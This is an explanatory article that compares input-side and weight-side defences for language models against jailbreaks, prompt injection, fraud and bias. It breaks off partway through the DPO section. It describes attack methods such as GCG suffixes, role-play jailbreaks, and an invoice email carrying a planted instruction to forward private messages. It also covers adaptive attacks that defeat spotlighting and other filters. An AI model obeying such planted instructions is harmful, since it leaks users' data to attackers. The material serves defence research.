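# Input-side and weight-side safety interventions for language models, compared across jailbreaks, prompt injection, fraud and bias

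## What are input-side and weight-side interventions, and which threats do they address?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. People use such models to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, act on their behalf, for example by reading and answering their email. The models fail in several ways. A user can get one to give dangerous instructions, a stranger can hide a command in a web page that the model reads, a scammer can mislead it, and it can repeat a stereotype in answer to an innocent question.

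Engineers can try to prevent such failures with input-side interventions, which filter or rewrite the text that reaches the model, or attach a warning to it. They can also use weight-side interventions, which change the model's numerical weights, most often through further training. A company that rents a model over the internet can nearly always put a filter in front of it, but often has no access to its weights.

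### From request to answer

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer transforms them using the model's weights, which are the same for every request. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent the strength of connection between the nodes of a neural network. The numbers that each layer produces are called activations, and they depend on the text. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The software then picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the following token.

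Training sets the weights. During pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the model learns patterns from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. If those examples show the model refusing dangerous requests, the weights shift to make refusals more likely, which affects every later request.

A language model rarely reads only the user's question. The application's developer usually puts a system prompt before it, which is a standing instruction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives the example of telling the model that it is a helpful financial assistant and should answer concisely. The input may also include retrieved documents, web pages and the results of software tools. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, with no separate channels for instructions and data, and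 NIST traces many security weaknesses to this design. It compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects ordinary data.

A defence can act at several points on this path. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, sorts external checks by when they run. Some inspect the request before the model receives it, some use signals from inside the model while it computes, and some inspect the finished answer before the user sees it. When a check raises an alarm, the system replaces the answer with a stock apology. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) uses the same three stages. Fine-tuning falls outside them because it happens before any request arrives. If the model is an agent, meaning it can use tools such as an email program, software can also examine each action before it runs.

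### The dividing rule and its borderline cases

Most defences change either what the protected model reads or the model itself. The protected model is the one whose behaviour the defence is meant to keep safe. An input-side intervention blocks, rewrites or adds to what that model reads, without changing its weights or activations. A weight-side intervention changes the model's weights or edits its activations.

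Whether an intervention is input-side or weight-side depends on which model it protects. A guard model is a separate model that judges whether a text is safe. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that its developers fine-tuned for this purpose. Although fine-tuning changed the guard model's own weights, using it to screen requests is an input-side intervention, because it blocks some requests from reaching the chatbot and leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged. The same reasoning applies to defences that use heavy computation to produce a piece of text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, RPO, which uses gradients (measures of how small changes to the input would alter the model's output) to find a protective prompt. RPO is also input-side, because the prompt is only extra text for the model to read.

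Whether an intervention is input-side or weight-side depends on which model is being protected, and that model may itself be a fraud detector. Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide whether a message is a scam. Fine-tuning that model on scam messages is weight-side because it changes the model's weights. Giving it company policies and known scams to consult before it decides, as the detector in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) does, is input-side. If the bank then uses the same fine-tuned detector to screen messages before they reach a customer-service chatbot, the detector is a guard model, which is an input-side intervention for the chatbot.

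Methods that use a model's activations are harder to classify. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input, for instance to estimate whether the current request is an attack. It edits nothing, so it is not weight-side. If the system rejects requests that the probe flags, the defence works like an input filter, except that its operator needs access to the model's internals. Activation editing adds or removes a pattern in the activations while the model is running. It counts as weight-side even though the stored weights stay the same, because the model now computes something different from the same text.

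Some defences combine input-side and weight-side interventions. StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, puts instructions and data in separate fields of a special format and fine-tunes the model to respect the separation. The format alone would be an input-side intervention, but the fine-tuning makes StruQ a weight-side method, and we cannot tell from its results what the format would have achieved by itself.

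Output checks and rules that restrict what an agent's tools may do are neither input-side nor weight-side interventions. Many systems pair output checks with input checks, and one guard model can do both. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a second systematization that covers 272 studies of prompt security, points out that an output check cannot undo an action an agent has already carried out.

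Other papers group defences differently, which affects how far their results can be reused. *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) separates training-time defences from inference-time ones, which act while a finished model is running. Its inference-time group contains 13 methods and mixes input rewriting with output monitoring and control over how the model picks its next token, so an average over the group is weak evidence about input-side interventions alone. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides defences for agents into text-level, model-level and execution-level. It places detectors that only read a model's internal signals at the model level, alongside fine-tuning, which is sensible for comparing what access defences require but less useful for identifying what they change.

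### Four threats

The threats differ in who supplies the harmful input and in who suffers from the result.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a request to get something the developer has trained or instructed the model to withhold, such as directions for building a weapon. NIST describes role-play, in which the user asks the model to adopt a character without scruples, and encodings that the model can decode but that its safety training never covered. Most of the people harmed are outside the conversation.

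In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read while it works for a user, who is often the victim. Nasr and colleagues reproduce an example from a test with a simulated office assistant. The planted text was written as an access policy and listed steps that the assistant supposedly had to complete before it could continue the user's task. Those steps added an outsider to the company's chat workspace. Wang, Li and colleagues class the system prompt and the user's prompt as trusted input and tool output as untrusted, but both kinds end up in the same context. Some authors, including NIST, also use the term "direct" prompt injection for cases where the user overrides the system prompt. Below, prompt injection means the third-party kind, which NIST calls indirect.

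Fraud depends on deception, which Bengio and colleagues define as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of a goal. A scammer writes a message about an unpaid invoice or a job offer, and a model that advises the recipient or sorts the mail treats it as genuine. The user is honest, and the message need not contain any command to the model. The model misjudges the message, and the person who relies on it loses money or data. *FraudShield* (2026) tags suspicious phrases in the message before the model reads it. Fraud and prompt injection overlap, since the false access policy was also a lie, and NIST notes that injected text can make a chatbot recommend fraudulent products. The distinction still helps in choosing a defence, because a model that ignores every instruction in an email could still believe the email's false claims.

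Social bias usually has no attacker. In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, about two people who share an office, one who jogs after work and one who uses a wheelchair, and asked which of them is productive. The model chose the jogger, although the question did not contain enough information to decide. In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST traces bias to institutions and society, to unrepresentative data and to human habits of thought, and adds that each of these can operate without discriminatory intent. The people harmed are members of the group the answer misjudges, whether or not they use the model. If a user sets out to make a model write racist abuse, that is a jailbreak whose output happens to be biased.

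Testing for bias requires different evidence from testing a defence against attackers. An attacker looks for one input that works and may try thousands, so a defence that holds on typical inputs can still be worthless. Bias does its harm in ordinary answers to ordinary questions, without anyone searching for a failure. A slight bias across a million summaries of job applications may matter more than one offensive sentence that a tester took a day to extract. Evaluators therefore need a representative set of questions, covering many groups and situations, and a count of how often the answers are biased. Xu and colleagues use a Bias-Free Score, which for multiple-choice questions is the share of answers that either go against the stereotype or decline to choose. If a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 450 follow the stereotype, 250 go against it and 300 say that the information is insufficient,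 the score is 55%. However, a model that always went against the stereotype would score 100%, even though its answers would be just as groundless.

Each threat has drawn proposals from both sides. The table gives one typical example of each.

| Threat | Who supplies the harmful input | Who is usually harmed | Input-side example | Weight-side example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | People outside the conversation | A guard model screens the request | Fine-tuning on examples of refusals |
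| Prompt injection | A third party whose text the model reads | The user | Markers separate trusted from untrusted text | Fine-tuning to ignore instructions inside data |
| Fraud | A deceiver | The person who relies on the model's judgement | Tags highlight suspicious phrases | Fine-tuning a detector on altered scam messages |
| Social bias | Nobody in particular | Members of the misjudged group | A warning about bias follows the question | Fine-tuning on pairs of a stereotyped and an unstereotyped answer |

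### Measures of success and error

The most common measure of a defence against attackers is the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried. Suppose testers send 200 jailbreak prompts to a chatbot with a guard model in front of it. The guard model stops 150. The chatbot refuses 30 of the 50 that get through and answers the other 20, so the attack success rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. The guard model alone lets through 25%. Wang, Ji and colleagues report this rate separately because an attack has to get past both the guard and the model's own training.

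An attack's success rate also depends on whether one counts attempts or tasks. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 forbidden tasks and 100 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 10%. If those successes are spread over 60 different tasks, an attacker who makes all ten attempts succeeds at 60% of the tasks.

Hong and colleagues argue that an attack success rate depends on the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of prompts and the judge that labels the answers, so two rates are directly comparable only if all of these match. A low rate can also make a model look safer than it is. In their tests on models they ran themselves, 20.3% of prompts drew a harmful answer when asked plainly but a harmless one after an attack had rewritten them, sometimes because the model could not interpret the rewritten version. The share was 4.2% for models available only through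 a vendor's interface.

A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so evaluators also measure errors on harmless input. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a defence flags. A filter that flags 30 of 1,000 harmless messages has a rate of 3%. Because attacks are rare in most services, even this rate can make most alarms false. If 1,000 of a million messages are attacks and the filter catches 90% of them, it raises 900 correct alarms and about 30,000 false ones.

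Over-refusal is the corresponding fault in the model itself. The model refuses a harmless request, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. A model that refuses 20 of 250 such questions has an over-refusal rate of 8%. The two errors look alike to the user, but an engineer needs to tell them apart because changing a filter's threshold will not fix a model that has learned to refuse too much.

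How testers choose their attacks can matter more than any of these formulas. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks prepared without regard to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence and adjusts to it, usually over many attempts. Nasr and colleagues tested two input-side defences against prompt injection both ways. One marks off text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted passages, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The attack success rate was as low as 1% in the static test but rose above 95% for both defences once an automated search could adapt the attacks.

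Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs engineers used to build a defence and the inputs it receives in use. A scam filter developed on English emails might catch 95 of 100 scams in such emails but only 60 of 100 in transcripts of phone calls. This shift can happen without anyone intending it, but attackers can also exploit it. NIST, for example, lists translating a forbidden request into a less common language among the standard ways to jailbreak a model.

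## How do preprocessing, annotation and retrieval-augmented guarding work?

Preprocessing filters or rewrites a text before the protected model reads it. Annotation keeps the text and adds to it, and retrieval-augmented guarding compares the text with a store of known cases. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that can illustrate all three. A user regularly asks Google's Gemini model to summarise unread emails, and an attacker who knows this sends the user an email containing an instruction. Gemini fetches the new messages, reads the instruction, and calls a tool that forwards private emails to the attacker. Suppose the email looks like an ordinary invoice but contains, near the end, a one-line instruction to forward the ten latest messages to an outside address before writing the summary.

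### Preprocessing

A perplexity filter measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the filter computes

log PPL = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The filter blocks the text if the result exceeds a threshold T. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Fluent prose scores low and random strings score high, so the filter relies on the attack being gibberish.

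In 2023, the leading automated jailbreak was GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which searches for a short string of tokens that makes a model comply with a forbidden request when added to the end of it. The search picks tokens only for their effect, so the string is usually nonsense. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested three kinds of preprocessing against GCG in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. One was a filter that rejects text whose perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is to a language model, exceeds a threshold T. They set T at the highest perplexity of any plainly worded request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts. By design, the filter therefore let all of those requests through and relied on the model to refuse them, while catching requests with an added string.

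They also tried a windowed version, which scores short stretches of text separately so that ordinary text doesn't dilute the score of a nonsense string. For example, a prompt might have 80 ordinary tokens, each with probability 1/20, and 20 nonsense tokens, each with probability 1/10,000. Its overall perplexity would be only about 69, but a window of ten nonsense tokens would have a perplexity of 10,000. Without a filter, GCG succeeded in 79% of tests on Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, and in 96% on the similar Guanaco-7B. The plain filter let through at most 1% of the attack strings on any of five models, and the windowed filter let through none. Both filters also flagged many ordinary instructions, on average 6.3% for the plain filter and 8.9% for the windowed one.

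Jain and colleagues then let the attacker adapt by penalising high perplexity in the search. Nearly all the resulting strings passed the plain filter and about 20% passed the windowed one, but the attack then worked little better than the bare request. Shortening the string from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker more: 52% of these attacks succeeded against the model, and 32% passed a ten-token window. Jain and colleagues concluded that the text optimisers of the time were too weak to defeat even simple filters reliably, but warned that this could change quickly. Attackers did not need better optimisers, because they could write fluent attacks instead of nonsense strings. The line in the invoice email, for example, is ordinary English, and no perplexity threshold that lets normal business mail through would stop it.

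Paraphrasing has another model rewrite the input before the protected model reads it, on the assumption that the attack depends on exact wording. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo as the paraphraser. On Vicuna, the success rate of GCG attack strings fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests with no attack string. On Alpaca-7B, which had very little safety training, it fell only from 96% to 88%, because the model answered most harmful requests even after paraphrasing had removed the string. Paraphrasing can therefore restore the protected model's own refusals, but it can add few new ones, except when the paraphraser itself declines to rewrite a harmful request. It also made answers to harmless instructions worse, by about 10% for Vicuna and 15% for Guanaco on a standard comparison.

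A faithful paraphrase of the invoice email would keep the planted instruction, because the instruction is part of the email's content. The paraphraser is also a language model reading the attacker's text. Jain and colleagues noticed that theirs occasionally answered a prompt instead of rewording it. In a white-box test, where the attacker knows the paraphraser's weights, they also found an input that made a different paraphraser reproduce an attack string exactly.

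Retokenization is a milder form of disruption. A tokenizer builds tokens by starting with single characters and merging pairs that often occur together. Retokenization skips some of these merges at random, so "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". The spelling stays the same, but the text is split into more, smaller tokens. This can disrupt attacks that depend on a particular combination of tokens. When Jain and colleagues skipped 40% of merges, the success rate of GCG on Vicuna fell from 79% to 52%. However, the success rate of harmful requests without any attack string rose from 6% to 11%. The model had apparently learned to refuse requests in their usual tokenization and did so less reliably when the tokens were unfamiliar. The planted line in the email would also survive retokenization, since the model would still be able to read it along with the invoice.

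*SAID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared all three methods on newer attacks, including AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts, and DeepInception, which hides the request inside nested stories. The table gives the results for Vicuna-7B. A model-based judge scored the harmfulness of answers from 1 (safe) to 5, and a separate test scored the quality of answers to ordinary requests, also out of 5.

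| Defence | Harm under GCG | Harm under AutoDAN | Harm under DeepInception | Quality on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.86 | 3.68 | 3.84 |
| Perplexity filter | 1.00 | 4.86 | 3.68 | 3.59 |
| Paraphrasing | 1.86 | 3.26 | 3.88 | 3.71 |
| Retokenization | 2.22 | 2.82 | 3.20 | 3.32 |
| SAID | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.76 |

The perplexity filter stopped GCG completely but had no effect on the two fluent attacks. Paraphrasing slightly increased the harm from DeepInception, which works through its story rather than its exact wording.

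SAID, proposed by Chen and colleagues, rewrites the input only to judge whether it is harmful. The protected model first condenses the request to one sentence stating what the user wants, ignoring stories and formatting. The system then puts a short phrase such as "Can I" before that sentence and checks whether the model refuses. If it does, the system rejects the original request; otherwise it passes that request on unchanged, so a clumsy summary cannot worsen the final answer. SAID relies on the model recognising the aim as harmful once the disguise is gone. It therefore suits jailbreaks better than the invoice example, because forwarding ten emails is an acceptable aim in itself.

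A preprocessor for prompt injection could delete any instructions it finds in material that should contain only data. This works only if the attacker's instruction can be recognised and separated from the rest. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, explain why this is difficult. A request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account is harmless when the user types it and an attack when it arrives in a document. Business email is also full of instructions meant for human readers, such as "pay by Friday", and a summary that left them out would be of little use. Whether an instruction is an attack depends mostly on where it came from, which can't be determined from the wording alone.

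### Annotation

Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell where it came from. Hines and colleagues, at Microsoft, describe three versions. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the untrusted text, and the system prompt instructs the model never to obey anything between the two. Datamarking inserts a symbol throughout the text, for example in place of every space, so that the planted line would read "forward^the^ten^latest^messages". Encoding converts the text into a scheme such as base64, which uses only letters, digits and a few symbols, so the model has to decode the email to summarise it.

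The test used 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, more than half of these attacks succeeded in a summarisation task. Telling the model not to take instructions from the document changed almost nothing. Delimiters cut the success rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding cut it to zero. When the model had to answer questions about the documents, attack success rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. Datamarking did not reduce the model's accuracy on four standard language tasks, but encoding severely reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which made mistakes in decoding. GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

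These results are for 2023 models and a crude attack. The test also counted an attack as successful only if it displaced the summary altogether. It did not cover cases where the assistant does what both the user and the attacker want, such as summarising the invoice and also forwarding the ten messages.

Hines and colleagues also considered how an attacker who had read the system prompt would respond. They advise against delimiters because the attacker can easily type the closing symbol and continue as if outside the untrusted block. An attack written without spaces would escape a datamarking scheme that only replaces spaces, so they recommend placing the marks at random positions. They also recommend choosing a new marker for every request. With a marker of k characters drawn from a set of N, the chance of guessing it is 1/Nᵏ, or about one in 24 million for five characters from a set of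 30. Attackers can also exploit some encodings. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, so an attacker can write apparent nonsense that the defender's software converts into a readable command. Hines and colleagues argue that base64 does not allow this.

A secret marker stops an attacker from forging the boundary, but the model can still read the marked line as an instruction and follow it. Hines and colleagues say they do not clearly understand why spotlighting helps. Marks between words change how the tokenizer splits the text, so part of the benefit could come from the same disruption that retokenization causes.

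Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, without marking that text. The model reads "summarise my unread emails" again right after the invoice. This defence relies on the attack being effective because it is the last instruction in the context. Repeating the request weakens a planted line less if the line poses as a step in the user's task, as the one in the invoice does, than if it tells the model to forget the task. Spotlighting and sandwiching both failed against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

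For jailbreaks, an annotation can also be a general safety instruction, such as the protective prompt suffix that RPO (robust prompt optimization) searches for. The search is roughly a defensive version of GCG. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) includes the attacker in the search objective, which favours suffixes that keep the answer safe when the request already contains a jailbreak. The resulting suffix adds few tokens and can be used with other models. It reduced attack success considerably on two jailbreak benchmarks, although the paper states that it does not usually give full robustness and does not cover agents. An email assistant that can forward messages is an agent, so RPO was not built for the invoice example.

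Spotlighting, sandwiching and RPO add the same kind of text whatever the input contains. Safety Context Injection, which Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Context Injection*, propose for models that are available only through a vendor's interface, adds an assessment of the particular request. A guard reads the request x and either blocks it or writes a short report R. In the second case the protected model M receives the report followed by the request:

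answer = a standard refusal, if the guard blocks x; otherwise M(R ⊕ x),

where ⊕ means "followed by". An ordinary guard model passes on nothing except the decision to let a request through. Here its doubts reach the protected model too, which can take them into account in a borderline case.

The guard comes in two versions. In the one-pass version, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, a small guard model, labels the request safe, controversial or unsafe and names the kind of risk. The system blocks unsafe requests and adds a fixed-format report of about 28 tokens to the start of all others. In the agentic version, a larger model analyzes the request in several steps. It can call tools that extract names and relations, match known jailbreak patterns or run other classifiers, and it stops when it has enough evidence or reaches a limit. It then recommends blocking, flagging or allowing the request and writes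 a longer report, averaging about 300 tokens with DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 186 with GPT-OSS-20B.

Xu and colleagues tested both versions on four protected models with five families of jailbreak. The table shows attack success rates for one of these models, Qwen3-Thinking, based on its final answers to harmful requests from AdvBench.

| Attack | No defence | One-pass guard | Agent (DeepSeek-V3.2) | Agent (GPT-OSS-20B) |
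|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCite (false citations) | 82% | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| DRA (disguise and reconstruction) | 98% | 67% | 1% | 15% |
| Chain-of-Lure, single turn (a story) | 75% | 46% | 7% | 26% |
| Chain-of-Lure, multi-turn | 100% | 69% | 54% | 50% |
| AutoRAN (targets the model's reasoning) | 88% | 70% | 54% | 27% |

The agentic guard did better in nearly every case, and the best analyst depended on the attack. The remaining attack success rates probably overstate the harm, because Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a fixed list of refusal phrases. Under AutoRAN with the one-pass guard, 70% of answers counted as successes, but the average harm score was 1.30, where 1 means a refusal or a safe redirection. At most 30% of the answers can therefore have scored 2 or more, so more than half of the recorded successes must have been answers that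 the judge considered safe.

The results also combine blocked requests with requests that were passed on with a report attached, so they do not isolate the effect of the report, which is the new part of the method. Xu and colleagues did not test harmless requests, and a model that reads a warning before each question might well refuse more of them.

One of the study's examples shows how a report can mislead. The request asked for help with an "educational framework" about identity theft that covered the methods criminals use. The one-pass guard reported "Safe" with no risk categories, and the protected model praised the framework and offered to improve it. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the analyst, the report flagged the request as suspicious and the model answered cautiously, while GPT-OSS-20B blocked it. A wrong report could be worse than none if the protected model relies on it, though the study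 has no comparison that would settle this.

To protect the email assistant, the guard would have to read the fetched message as well as the user's harmless request. A useful report would identify a request in the invoice for the assistant to email an outsider. Xu and colleagues studied only jailbreaks, so this application is an extrapolation.

### Retrieval-augmented guarding

Retrieval-augmented guarding gives the guard known cases to compare each input with, whereas the guards described so far rely only on their training. An embedding model first turns the new text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software compares this list with the stored embeddings of known cases, for instance by the straight-line distance √Σ(uⱼ − vⱼ)², and fetches the nearest ones. A judge, usually a language model, then reads the new text together with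 the fetched cases and decides. If someone later discovers an attack that got past the judge, the operator adds it to the store. The software will then fetch it for similar texts, with no need to retrain a model.

When the invoice email first arrives, the store may contain nothing like it. Suppose the email gets through, the user notices the forwarded messages, and the operator stores the planted line with the label "unsafe". If the attacker then sends another user a delivery notice with a reworded version of the line, the guard finds the stored line and can use its label to block the message. Embedding emails in short passages helps, because the embedding of a whole delivery notice would mostly reflect the delivery rather than the planted line. Jain and colleagues scored text in windows to avoid the same dilution.

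*RePD* (Wang, Liu and Xiao, 2024), an early version, uses retrieval to help the protected model analyse a request. Many jailbreaks wrap a harmful question in a reusable template, such as a role-play script. RePD fetches the stored template most similar to the incoming prompt, inserts a random question from a second list, and shows the model how to separate the two. It then asks the model to do the same with the user's prompt, state the question it finds, and answer only if the question is harmless. On Vicuna-7B, attack success was 34% when the model was asked to separate template and question without a worked example, and 12% with one. The paper's text gives different figures for this comparison from those in its table, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

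Attackers who know a fixed prompt can work around it. In a test on Vicuna-7B, 76% of adaptive attacks succeeded against RePD with fixed wording, and 6% succeeded when the system randomly replaced words with synonyms for each request. Wang and colleagues report that 26% of the standard mix of attacks succeeded on the same model. This is higher than the 6% for adaptive attacks, which suggests that the adaptive search was not very strong.

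*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a content filter from Meta that uses retrieval inside a separate guard. For each new prompt, the guard fetches the two nearest safe and the two nearest unsafe examples, each with its label and a short explanation. A fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B reads them alongside the prompt and estimates the probability that the prompt is unsafe. The guard fetches both kinds because even an innocent prompt about a harmful subject will be close to unsafe examples, and the safe examples help distinguish it from a harmful one. The paper reports that changes to the library of examples take effect within minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining.

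Matching prompts by subject is a particular problem for jailbreaks, because two prompts that use the same trick may ask about different things, and the guard needs to recognise the trick. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025), which fetches examples of safe responses for the protected model to imitate, tests for this problem by filling a store with 50,000 harmful prompts and checking whether the four examples nearest to a new prompt belong to the same type of attack.

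*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this difficulty by storing prompts and attack strategies separately. The first store holds about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts, and the guard scores a new prompt by its similarity to the three nearest. If the score is too low to flag the prompt, a second check compares it with summaries of the attack strategies described in 30 research papers. GPT-4.1-mini runs both checks. A third store holds about 900 answers that successful jailbreaks have produced, and an output check uses them to examine the protected model's replies. When the output check catches an attack that the input checks missed, the system adds that prompt to the first store. It also regularly searches the web for new jailbreak collections and papers.

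Chang and colleagues tested GuardrailAgent on more than 1,400 harmful queries using ten jailbreak strategies. With ChatGLM3-6B as the protected model, the input checks detected 93.1% of the attacks and the whole system 93.9%. Llama Guard 4, the best of the other guards, detected 72.0% with input and output checks together. GuardrailAgent flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. Chang and colleagues chose three old, weakly defended models to protect so that they could isolate the guard's contribution. This choice matters little for detecting fixed prompts, but some attacks, such as PAIR and TAP, use another language model to refine a prompt against its target, and would have produced different prompts against stronger targets.

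To measure learning, Chang and colleagues emptied the stores and let the system build its prompt collection only from prompts it had missed. Input detection rose from 3.3% to an average of 80.0% after about 90 adversarial prompts. It rose quickly because most of the attack strategies reuse a template, so once the store holds one or two instances, every later one is a near copy. Detection of several template attacks soon approached 100%, but it stayed much lower for PAIR and TAP, whose prompts vary more.

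The loop also depends on the output check, because a miss that nobody notices never enters the store. In a separate test limited to jailbreaks that had drawn unsafe answers, the fully stocked input checks missed 13.7%, and the output check caught only 15.9% of those misses, so about five in six would never have entered the store. The email example is harder still, because a forwarded message leaves no suspicious answer for an output check to examine. To notice the miss, the operator would need a record of the agent's actions or a complaint from the user.

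Chang and colleagues also tried to evade retrieval by paraphrasing. GPT-4o-mini replaced words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until the similarity score fell below the threshold. This worked for 232 prompts (16.1%), but only 48 of them also got past the strategy check, and 20 of those (1.4% of the total) produced a successful jailbreak. The original prompts succeeded more often, at 4.9%, perhaps because rewording also weakened the attacks. But a real attacker could keep the originals that work and reword only the rest, so 4.9% is closer to a lower limit than to a worst case. The rewording also targeted only the similarity score, and an attacker who optimised against both checks and the protected model together would be a harder test.

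### Missing and misleading cases

Nearest-neighbour search always returns something, even if nothing in the store is relevant. The judge then reads examples that have little to do with the input and must rely on its training. This can greatly reduce performance, as Chen and colleagues found with Class-RAG. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a filter that ranks every unsafe prompt above every safe one. With a library built from its training data, Class-RAG scored 1.0 on test prompts from the same source but 0.229 on image-generator prompts from a different source. Adding 1,691 examples to the library raised the second score to 0.791 without retraining. However, these examples came from the same collections as the test prompts, so an operator can expect a similar improvement only after gathering examples of the new kind.

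RePD's performance dropped less when the store had no match. Attack success rose slightly for templates missing from the store but stayed below 15%, because the instruction to find the real question helps even without a good example. GuardrailAgent's strategy summaries provide a similar fallback. The outcome for the first invoice email would depend entirely on such a fallback.

Chen and colleagues corrupted Class-RAG's library by swapping all the labels and removing the explanations. The guard then classified 99.5% of the safe test prompts as unsafe, but only 12.3% of the unsafe prompts as safe. They attribute the difference to the safety training of the underlying Llama model, which led it to keep classifying most harmful content as unsafe despite the false labels. Contamination would thus be more likely to block legitimate users than to let attacks in, at least for content that the model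 already recognizes as harmful. The planted line in the invoice about forwarding emails is not such content, so a guard might follow a false "safe" label for it much more readily.

Contamination can be accidental. One of the public collections that GuardrailAgent imported as jailbreaks also contained harmless prompts, including a template for planning a trip, so the system flagged a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome. GuardrailAgent chooses new collections automatically, partly by their downloads and likes, so an attacker could try to plant entries by publishing a collection and inflating its popularity. Chang and colleagues did not test this. An operator can reduce the risk by having a person review new entries, but this loses some of the speed that makes retrieval attractive.

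## How do fine-tuning and representation editing work?

If an invoice email containing a planted instruction gets past an input-side defence, the model is as likely to follow the instruction as it would be without the defence. Weight-side interventions try to change how the model responds to the instruction. Fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and the training algorithm determines which weights change. Representation editing starts from an assumption about how the model encodes a concept, such as refusal or a person's gender, and alters that encoding.

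### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of an input x and a desired answer y. The loss for one pair is

L = −log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the answer in turn. If a two-token answer gets probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, then p is 0.1 and the loss is about 2.3. The algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and continues with the next examples. To save memory, engineers often freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

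*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) used supervised fine-tuning to teach a model the difference between instructions and data. The application supplies the two separately, and a program called the front end joins them with reserved markers. The front end also deletes any copies of these markers from the data, repeating the deletion until none remain because removing one marker can join the two halves of another. This prevents attackers from forging the markers, which they can do with ordinary delimiters.

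The model still has to learn what the markers mean. Chen, Piet and colleagues started from a public set of instructions with correct answers and left half of the examples unchanged. In another quarter of the examples, they added an instruction from a different example to the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, they added a fake answer to make the original task seem finished, followed by a new instruction. The desired answer always responds only to the original instruction. For the email assistant, such an example would have "summarise my unread emails" in the instruction field, an invoice with a stray request in the data field, and an ordinary summary as the answer. The added instructions can be harmless, because the model only has to learn to ignore instructions that appear in the data.

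On two small models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, StruQ cut the success rate of every handwritten attack from as much as 96% to 2% or less, with little change in the quality of answers. GCG still succeeded in more than half of the tests on both models. TAP, which uses a model to write its attacks, succeeded in 9% of tests on Llama and 36% on Mistral. Most of TAP's injections were closely related to the user's task. When the task was to give directions to Hollywood, for example, the injection was an instruction to print "hacked" to signal arrival. StruQ's training examples contained only unrelated instructions, so they gave the models little training on injections disguised as part of the task.

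### Direct preference optimization

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) traces StruQ's weakness to its loss, which rewards the right answer but does not penalize the wrong one. In a classifier with two outputs, making one more likely makes the other less likely. But a language model with a vocabulary of V tokens has Vᴸ possible answers of length L, so training can raise the probability of the right answer while hardly changing the probability of the one the attacker wants.

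Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate model to score answers. Each DPO example has an input x, a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋. The loss is

L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)) − log(π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)) ] ),

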